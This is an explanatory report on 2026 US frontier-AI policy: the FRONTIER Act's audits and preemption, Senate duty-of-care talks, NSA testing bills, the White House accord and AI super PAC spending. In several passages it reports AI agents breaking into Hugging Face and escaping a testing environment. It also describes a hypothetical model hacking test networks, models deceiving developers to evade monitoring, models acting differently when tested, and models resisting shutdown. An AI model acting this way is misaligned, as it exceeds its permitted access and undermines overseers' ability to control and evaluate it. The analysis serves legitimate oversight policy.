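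Safety and consumer groups thought neither company had gone far enough. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, that independent audits be compulsory, and that states keep the right to pass stricter laws. In their June plans, both companies accepted outside checks, but each developer would still write its own safety framework, and neither company asked Congress to let the government set the standard for passing. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would design tests but not set a score that models must reach. Anthropic would leave it mainly to evaluators to judge when a risk is significant.

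## How each side responded to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after OpenAI published its blueprint. On 23 July they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), based on the draft's rules for frontier developers. Under both versions, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would examine the largest developers. Neither version would require developers to submit models for government testing before release. Most groups that opposed the draft did so because it would preempt state laws.

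### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold. It sorts their developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies.

| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
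| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | The same, plus a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | All of these, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, which reports at least every six months |

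The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A model passes only if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor that expects a model to speed up medical research could accept more risk than one that doesn't.

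The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, but unless it raised a constitutional claim, no court could review the order until it became final, so a company could lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. By comparison, the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days.

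This procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another export-control order, because the June order cited the risk of foreign military use, and a later secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

A clause in the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets.

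### Objections to the audits

NetChoice made the clearest complaint about the audits. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The concern is reasonable because an assessor has to see how a developer's safeguards work and may later work for a rival.

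The bill gives developers some protection by letting them redact trade secrets from published reports, restrict yearly auditors' note-taking, and make those auditors work on their premises. It also gives licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, but this doesn't appear to stop a developer from suing an assessor that leaks the developer's secrets.

Hedger's reference to entrepreneurs didn't suit the draft well, because the draft required audits only of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The reference suits the bill a little better, because a company that had earned just over $50 million in three years would need a yearly audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI. Such a company isn't small, but it may be young and still depend on investors' money.

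BSA and ITI, the software and hardware associations, supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In 2024 both had asked Congress for a federal institute that could test models only with the developers' consent, so backing a draft with compulsory audits was a considerable step. They probably did so largely because the draft promised a single national rule.

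Others thought the oversight was too weak. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan was inadequate for the dangers of advanced AI.

Branch's complaint applies even more to the bill. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and put it in charge of the auditors. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, but authorises no budget for the office. Fees from developers would pay only for registration. Congress could fund the office in another law, but if it didn't, the under secretary would have almost no staff to read the reports.

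Safety advocates generally supported the audits. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought going without outside auditors was riskier than relying on them. After the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called it a "positive step" because it recognises that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

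### Objections to preemption

The draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Unions objected immediately. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she would applaud any serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but would not accept preventing states from acting. The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry.

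Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had supported federal oversight by endorsing the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. Its president, Brad Carson, still opposed the draft because states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Steinhauser liked the audits but also wanted states to keep the lead. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

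Opposition came from both parties. On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter". Representative Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

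Trahan told Hendrix that she took the criticism seriously and said, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She said preemption without such a standard would be a moratorium, which she wouldn't support. She wanted Congress to regulate how frontier models are built and states to regulate how they are used in hiring, housing, health care and credit. She also defended the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to review whether the law worked.

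Her distinction between building and using AI would have protected much of what civil-rights groups want from the states. A bias audit of a hiring program, for example, concerns how an employer uses the program. But the distinction is harder to apply when complying with a state rule about use requires changing how a developer trains the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gave the example of a chatbot law that required changes in training or design before release.

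### Bullock's case against a draft he admired

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI approved of the bill's oversight provisions but opposed the bill. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause.

Bullock argued for the federal rules on the grounds that the federal government will have to handle AI if it becomes a serious national-security problem within a few years, and can't build a competent regulator in months. He also thought federal rules could improve on the states' own. California's SB 53 makes developers publish a safety framework but does little to make them publish a good one. Bullock cited xAI, which complied with a bare, general document. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard.

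He saw the same problem in Illinois's audits. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by causing developers as little trouble as possible. Illinois's law does not explicitly authorize detailed rules against this, whereas the draft would have let CAISI license auditors, regulate their conflicts of interest and revoke their licences.

Bullock objected to preemption partly on legal grounds. He doubted that courts would read the draft as displacing only the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as some commentators did. Courts often consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law reserved for national regulation. On that reasoning, the draft would almost certainly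 have displaced parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might also have displaced state laws on child safety in chatbots.

He worried more about laws that states had not yet passed. States usually make rules sooner than the federal government does, so preemption could leave the country with a 2026 law when 2028 models create new dangers. I think this is his best argument, because nobody can predict which laws a state will need, and Congress has been slow to pass any.

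Bullock expected most safety advocates, and others such as child-safety groups, to support the bill or become neutral if Congress narrowed its preemption to state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incidents, and replaced those laws with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

### What changed by July, and who moved

The July bill came close to the trade Bullock described. It confined preemption to those three subjects and expressly protected state laws on children's safety, the use of AI and government purchasing. Trahan's office had expected the draft to displace a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. That law would probably survive under the July bill because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

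But the bill dropped the three-year limit that Trahan had defended in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired together with its freeze on state laws. The bill made both the duties and the freeze permanent. This is better for anyone who wants lasting federal duties. It is worse for states, which would lose fewer powers than under the draft but would get none of them back unless Congress acted.

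The bill also sets no separate start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably take effect on enactment, a year before the requirements for safety frameworks and yearly audits. California could be unable to enforce SB 53 before any federal framework requirement had replaced it. Congress could close this gap by starting preemption on the day the corresponding federal requirements begin.

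Several changes strengthened the oversight:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of 15 days.
- A model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that raised catastrophic risk, would count as an incident.
- The commerce secretary gained the power to issue emergency orders, whereas the draft gave no agency a veto.

The incident rule also covers "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. The companies' June proposals did not clearly cover that incident. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said a model's escape from its developer's testing environment that week "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte,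 2026).

The lack of a whistleblower section weakens the bill. The draft had one, though Bullock considered it inadequate because it protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, and a company can create a serious danger without breaking federal law.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the draft's preemption, backed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause over seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. This support is the best evidence for Bullock's prediction, but it comes from only one group. On 16 September ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and others asked Senate leaders to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. Narrow preemption would still prevent that on the three subjects that matter most to safety advocates, so the clause's scope wasn't their only problem with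 it.

The table separates each group's view of oversight from its view of preemption. The last column is an inference from the reasons each group gave.

| Group | Audits and federal oversight | Preemption | Likely response if preemption went |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Fears for trade secrets | Wants national rules in place of state ones | Firmer opposition |
| BSA and ITI | Backed the draft | Accepted it as part of the draft | Weaker support |
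| Alliance for Secure AI | In favour | Opposed | Support |
| ARI | In favour of binding federal rules | Opposed | Support |
| AFL-CIO | Would welcome serious regulation | Opposed | Support or neutrality |
| Public Citizen | Wants federal staff to enforce the rules | Opposed | Support if Congress funds enforcement |
| Teachers' and flight attendants' unions | Thought the draft favoured the industry | Opposed | Unclear |
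| House Democrats' AI commission | Thought the draft too weak | Lieu accepts a federal floor | Depends on the strength of the rules |

Removing preemption would therefore win over several of the loudest opponents, but it would take away the bill's main benefit to industry and abandon a stated aim of its Republican sponsors. Houchin supported the draft because she wanted to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", and Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption.

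Some civil-rights groups also worry that bills on catastrophic risk crowd out work on present harms, but the FRONTIER Act could do less direct damage to state civil-rights laws after its preemption was narrowed.

OpenAI does not fit neatly into any of these groups. In September it supported the audit requirement without endorsing the bill, according to CBS News. It had already asked Congress for independent assessments and for preemption of state laws on the same risks, so those parts of the bill should have suited it. It may have been cautious because the bill's emergency orders would let the government stop a release, a power that OpenAI's own plan would not grant.

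### Private assessors or government review

The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses Bullock's criticism of paid auditors. To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would lose the licence if models it had verified fell below the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. For the yearly audit, the fee could not depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

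The developer would still choose its assessor, and very few companies would need one. If seven developers reached the top tier and an assessor had two of them as clients, losing one could halve its income. The threat of losing its licence gives the assessor a reason to be strict, but it works mainly after something has gone wrong. Having the under secretary assign assessors would address their dependence on clients more directly. In June, Anthropic suggested random assignment for high-stakes cases.

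Assessors' immunity from lawsuits makes the incentive worse. A victim of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill therefore protects a careless assessor almost as fully as a careful one. Some protection is reasonable because a small auditing firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. Limiting immunity to assessors who had followed their approved methods would attract firms while keeping the penalty for negligence.

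The shortage of assessors could also delay the strictest duty indefinitely. Very large developers would have a year to hire an assessor, starting when the under secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the year would never begin, although preemption would already have taken effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many assessors existed, whether they could meet demand and whether they were independent, but its reports would not end the delay. A shortage could also be a barrier to entry for newcomers, though only when they reached the top tier.

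Even a diligent assessor might have little effect on a particular release. Suppose a developer in the top tier plans to release a model called Heron on 1 May. In February the assessor found the company's safeguards adequate. On 20 April, after seeing Heron break into the test network in six of twenty runs, the assessor decides that this finding no longer holds. It has until 27 April to report to the government and the developer, and the developer then has until 4 May to reply. The developer can still release Heron on 1 May, before its reply is due.

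If the assessor thought the danger imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could stop the release. Otherwise, a developer that refused to follow the assessor's advice would not by that refusal alone violate the statute. The under secretary would write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so much depends on regulations that don't yet exist. Bullock had criticized a similar uncertainty in the draft. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix the problem, but the emergency orders do so only for the most urgent cases.

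The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would instead have the NSA review Heron before release. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations.

Under that arrangement, the NSA would review a model before its public release, and the reviewers' income would not depend on the developer. But the NSA's hacking work gives it a different conflict of interest. Government review also has a capacity problem. A shortage of private assessors delays the assessment requirement, while a shortage of NSA staff would let the model through by default, because the bill treats a lack of response as approval.

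Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would examine risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which a review before release can easily miss, and the secretary could stop that use. Congress could combine the two approaches. The government could use a test to decide whether Heron is ready for release, while licensed assessors monitored how the company managed its models the rest of the year. Congress would have to fund the government's part, which the FRONTIER Act currently does not do.

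### Trahan's November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act made little progress before the election. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the latest action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats won both chambers in November. Axios had predicted in June that if they won the House, their own framework would probably replace the bipartisan one.

Trahan then began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. The audit duty is ambitious because auditors have no accepted way to measure that risk, though they could check how much of its research a company had handed over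 to its models and who was supervising them.

Preempting only weaker state laws would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum. This would give the state legislators and ARI most of what they asked for, and it matches what Lieu has said he would accept. Developers would gain very little, because they would have to comply with the federal law and could still face stricter rules in several states. BSA, ITI and the bill's Republican sponsors would have much less reason to support it.

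Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. The June draft had Republican sponsors but lacked the Democratic co-chairs' backing, while the rewrite may have the co-chairs but no Republicans. If Trahan needs Republican votes again, she could offer a time limit on preemption, as she did in June, or delay preemption until the assessors start work. Either would give companies one set of rules for a time without permanently ending states' power to regulate the subject.

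## The autumn 2026 Senate proposals and the White House accord

While the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House, a small group of senators tried to agree on a frontier AI bill that both parties could pass before the end of 2026. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also had a say. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September they had published nothing and the talks had stalled. That day, Cruz blocked a separate Democratic bill, and President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety.

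### What the senators were negotiating

CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report of 11 September, describes a proposed "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Reuters added that the commerce secretary would be able to ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Aides and lobbyists described these terms to Reuters while senators were still discussing them, so the reports don't establish that any senator had accepted them.

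A duty of care has an advantage over a list of required tests because it becomes stricter as testers learn more. But a developer may not know in advance what would satisfy it, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that took the protected file in six of twenty runs, adds a filter and closes suspicious accounts. If rival developers do no more, Heron's developer can argue that it met the usual standard. American courts do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable, but they often give it weight, and with only about five frontier developers, that practice could be poor. The secretary could also use the government's own test results to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

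The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have. If officials could block a release without a judge's approval, Heron would stay off the market while its developer sued. If they had to persuade a judge first, as Anthropic's draft bill proposed in October, Heron would go on sale on 1 May unless the judge blocked it before then.

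In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. That is close to the narrow preemption in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

These terms went well beyond what Cruz had seemed willing to consider in May 2025, when he attacked audits and "heavy-handed prior approval". They also combined the stronger part of OpenAI's plan, government testers, with the stronger part of Anthropic's, the power to block.

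### Why the talks stalled

The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar said publicly that a bill had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said he aimed to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". On its face, this leaves out hacking, although the incidents that had alarmed Congress that summer were break-ins by AI agents. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) also reported that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go.

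Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, reviewed the bill and declined to back it as a first step. In a Reuters interview published in The Straits Times as *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called it well intentioned but said much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. His account is hard to reconcile with the government auditors and blocking power that aides had described a few days earlier. Either the draft was changing quickly or those provisions were less secure than the aides suggested.

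The companies and advocates wanted different bills. OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, but without a power to stop a release. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode, Public Citizen and others asked Senate leaders to make audits compulsory, have the government set the safety standards and let states go further. The Senate terms met much of the first two requests but conflicted with the third. Trade associations do not appear to have taken a public position on the terms, which would have been difficult without a text. The Little Tech Association, which more than 200 startups and investors launched in July, had other priorities and pressed for competition bills and open AI systems, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

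The short congressional schedule and Trump's position made agreement less urgent. The House planned to meet for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which gave Republicans little reason to accept a difficult compromise he might veto. Even so, Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule, said that day that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without losing the AI race.

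Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed the standstill to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee vote would have to wait until the session after the election. He had already cancelled a vote scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Lack of time explains why no bill passed in September, but the dispute over testers better explains why the senators could not publish one.

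### Warner's July testing bill

Warner had introduced his own bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under the bill, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release (U.S. Senate, 2026).

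The NSA would then offer "voluntary" security guidance, which the developer could ignore. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and OpenAI's plan, the bill would therefore require government evaluation without giving the government a veto.

Warner's bill has no computing or revenue threshold. It covers any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. It would therefore cover cheap but dangerous models that the thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exclude, as well as open-weight models that users could retrain. But a small developer might not know whether the law applied to it. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with members from several agencies, AI companies and outside research, would decide which abilities count. The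 board would have 90 days to form, but the section requiring developers to hand over models sets no separate start date, so developers might at first have to guess whether their models are covered.

A developer that withheld a model would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum adds up to $36.5 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. To avoid the fine, the developer would have to withdraw the model from sale and give the NSA access within seven days of notice from the attorney general, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine itself.

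The bill's most useful provision would let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, use a secure facility to test a new model's effects on their systems before its public release. A water company might learn in April, for example, that Heron can break into its controllers. Warner told Reuters that he feared swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital, and this provision is well suited to that threat. Three weeks is still very little time for a hospital to fix the weaknesses it finds.

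The bill would do less about accidents during development. The duty it imposes begins when a developer plans to release a model, so it would not have covered the model OpenAI was testing when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Incident reporting under the bill is voluntary. Giving the NSA model weights also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency hacks foreign computers.

Public endorsements of the bill are hard to find. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) names outside supporters for the senator's bills on data centres, worker training and doctoral study, but none for this one. Four Democratic colleagues did join Warner in criticising the existing system, in an August letter to the administration about its unpredictable treatment of new models and its opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press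 Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### The AI Safety Board bill

In late September, Senate Democrats tried to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board and give reviewers access to a frontier model 45 days before its release. Reviewers would get access to Heron on 17 March, more than three weeks earlier than under Warner's July bill.

The extra time would allow a more thorough evaluation and give the developer longer to fix any problems it finds. It need not delay the release by 45 days, because the developer could prepare the launch during the review. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before they sell it. If Heron's developer retrained it in April, the reviewers would have examined a different model from the one sold, and their review would be of little use unless substantial changes required another test.

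Cruz objected to the bill on 29 September. The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote only if no senator objects, so his objection was enough to block it. Democrats probably did not expect a contested AI bill to pass this way, but the attempt forced a Republican to oppose it publicly five weeks before the election. We cannot tell from the objection how many senators would have voted for the bill. Cruz also had a reason to object that was largely unrelated to the 45 days: his committee would normally handle such a bill, and he still hoped to write his own.

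Warner vowed to keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 1 October 2026). The Senate had passed two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, which suggests that the obstacle was opposition to AI regulation rather than a lack of floor time.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026) described the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's four layers of control leave the main decisions to each company.

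| Layer | What the company promises | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking systems unintentionally | Which tests to run and what result is too dangerous |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | The team's staff and authority |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Whom to hire |
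| Committee of the board | Receive the reports and see that repairs happen | Whether to delay a release |

The third layer matters most for mandatory testing, and it is the narrower kind of third-party audit. The outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Heron's developer designed its controls to tolerate six successful break-ins in twenty, an auditor could conclude that they were working as intended. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so results from different companies may not be comparable.

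The accord improves on the June executive order by covering biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and by applying during training, when the summer's accidents happened. Meta, which had no federal testing agreement in May, will probably have to change the most to comply, but Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step". The accord gives the government no access to models and no power over them, and a company that breaks it faces mainly embarrassment. In July, Bloomberg had reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator like FINRA, which licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers and can expel firms from the business.

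Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord fell short of what ARI, Encode and Public Citizen had requested earlier that month, because the companies set their own standards and only promise the audits. State laws remained in force because a voluntary agreement cannot displace them.

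The sponsors of three state AI safety laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, had called for an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). The White House accord includes outside checks but no commitment to slow development.

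In the accord, Trump and six companies allowed that lawmakers might one day reasonably turn the four layers into binding rules. This may help supporters of a law, since a sponsor could put the four layers into a bill and ask the signatories to support it. Such a bill would still not require a government test or a good score.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

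The ban's scope depends on whether a model must meet all of these criteria or only one. OpenAI's agents had already entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, and by September the company reported that its agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people days. If one criterion is enough, the ban might cover products already on sale. If all are required, it would not cover a model that is extremely good at hacking but shuts down on command.

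The bill's known supporters are mostly on the left of the Democratic Party. Representative Ro Khanna of California co-sponsored it, and Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, used it as the basis for his own plan, which would also ban recursive self-improvement. Khanna also plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI have called for prohibitions with similar aims, but those calls are not endorsements of this bill.

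### Why some advocates find testing insufficient

Advocates of a ban or a slowdown doubt that any test could give enough assurance. If Heron had failed in all twenty runs, and the runs were independent, evaluators could be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate was below about 14 percent. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a success, which is feasible for an automated hacking exercise but hardly for a laboratory study with human volunteers. Even then, an attacker with better tools might succeed where the evaluators failed, and a model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

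Timing is another difficulty. Accidents can happen before a model is tested, and if AI makes research much faster, a company may have a better model before evaluators finish examining the last one. The AI company employees who signed the July letter on pacing wanted governments to preserve the option to "buy time" for security measures and oversight, but they did not ask for a pause.

According to Reuters, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". For anyone who shares that belief, a duty to take reasonable care, or 45 days of access, is a weak response. Warner called talk of human extinction "over the top", so he and Sanders disagree partly about which disaster is likely. Warner fears attacks that a bank or hospital could survive with enough warning, which a government test can provide.

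The limits of testing justify caution about good results, but they do not show that a ban would work better, because its enforcers would depend on the same imperfect tests. A pause on all advanced development would avoid part of that problem by relying on something easier to measure, such as computing power, but it would also stop many harmless models. An American pause would not bind Chinese developers unless the two governments made a verifiable agreement.

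### What the parties and outside groups want from the new Congress

After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, withheld his endorsement in the race for Democratic leader. He wanted the winner to have a "day one plan for responsible regulation", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. He asked both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to create a select committee on AI. His priorities were strong requirements for third-party evaluation, protection against national security threats and clear rules for holding companies accountable.

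Van Hollen supported a joint committee. A spokeswoman for Schumer, the favourite in the vote set for 1 December, promised comprehensive legislation and said he was working with the incoming committee heads. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details of the joint committee proposal, and Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health and labour, did not immediately endorse it. A single committee could give frontier testing the staff and attention it has lacked, but it could also spend months arguing over jurisdiction with committees that already have bills.

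Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee "makes no sense", but he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Democrats will need several Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Cruz is the Republican who has negotiated most seriously over such a bill. Cantwell, who would normally succeed him as chair, has published a framework requiring prompt reports when a developer loses control of an agent, a critical safeguard fails or a model shows dangerous hacking ability. Warner, who may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wants testers to find the danger before an incident, so he could work on testing while Cantwell works on incident reporting.

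In the House, Ted Lieu plans to push his AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Wiener, newly elected to the House, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. Before the election, Jay Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined AI package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

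Congress met none of the outside groups' main demands in 2026, so those demands carry over to the next Congress. ARI, Encode and Public Citizen still want government standards, compulsory audits and freedom for the states, while OpenAI still wants one national system. Watchdog groups and technology experts also wrote to Congress on 31 July asking it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. An investigation is the easiest request for Democrats to grant, because committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without 60 votes or the president's signature. It could establish what OpenAI's testers knew before the break-in, which would help Congress decide whether a test before release comes too late.

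## Campaign spending on AI rules in the 2026 midterms

While Congress failed to agree on a testing bill, AI companies, their executives and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state AI laws, while the other, the Public First groups, wants stricter oversight and a larger role for the states. Both networks cared more about who should regulate AI than about whether the government should test models, so their spending is only indirect evidence of who supports or opposes federal testing.

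### The committees and their donors

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supplied nearly all of the disclosed money behind Leading the Future, a committee that started in August 2025. It raised $50.3 million by the end of that year, according to its first report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026). The FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March lists one more gift, of $25 million. By then, a16z and its founders had given $50 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles FEC data, still put the main committee's total at about $75 million in November, so it had raised almost nothing since February.

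In April the network announced more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but FEC filings confirm only a little over half of that. Its earlier figure of $125 million included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, NOTUS reported.

On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action finances three super PACs. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which suggests the company gave more after February.

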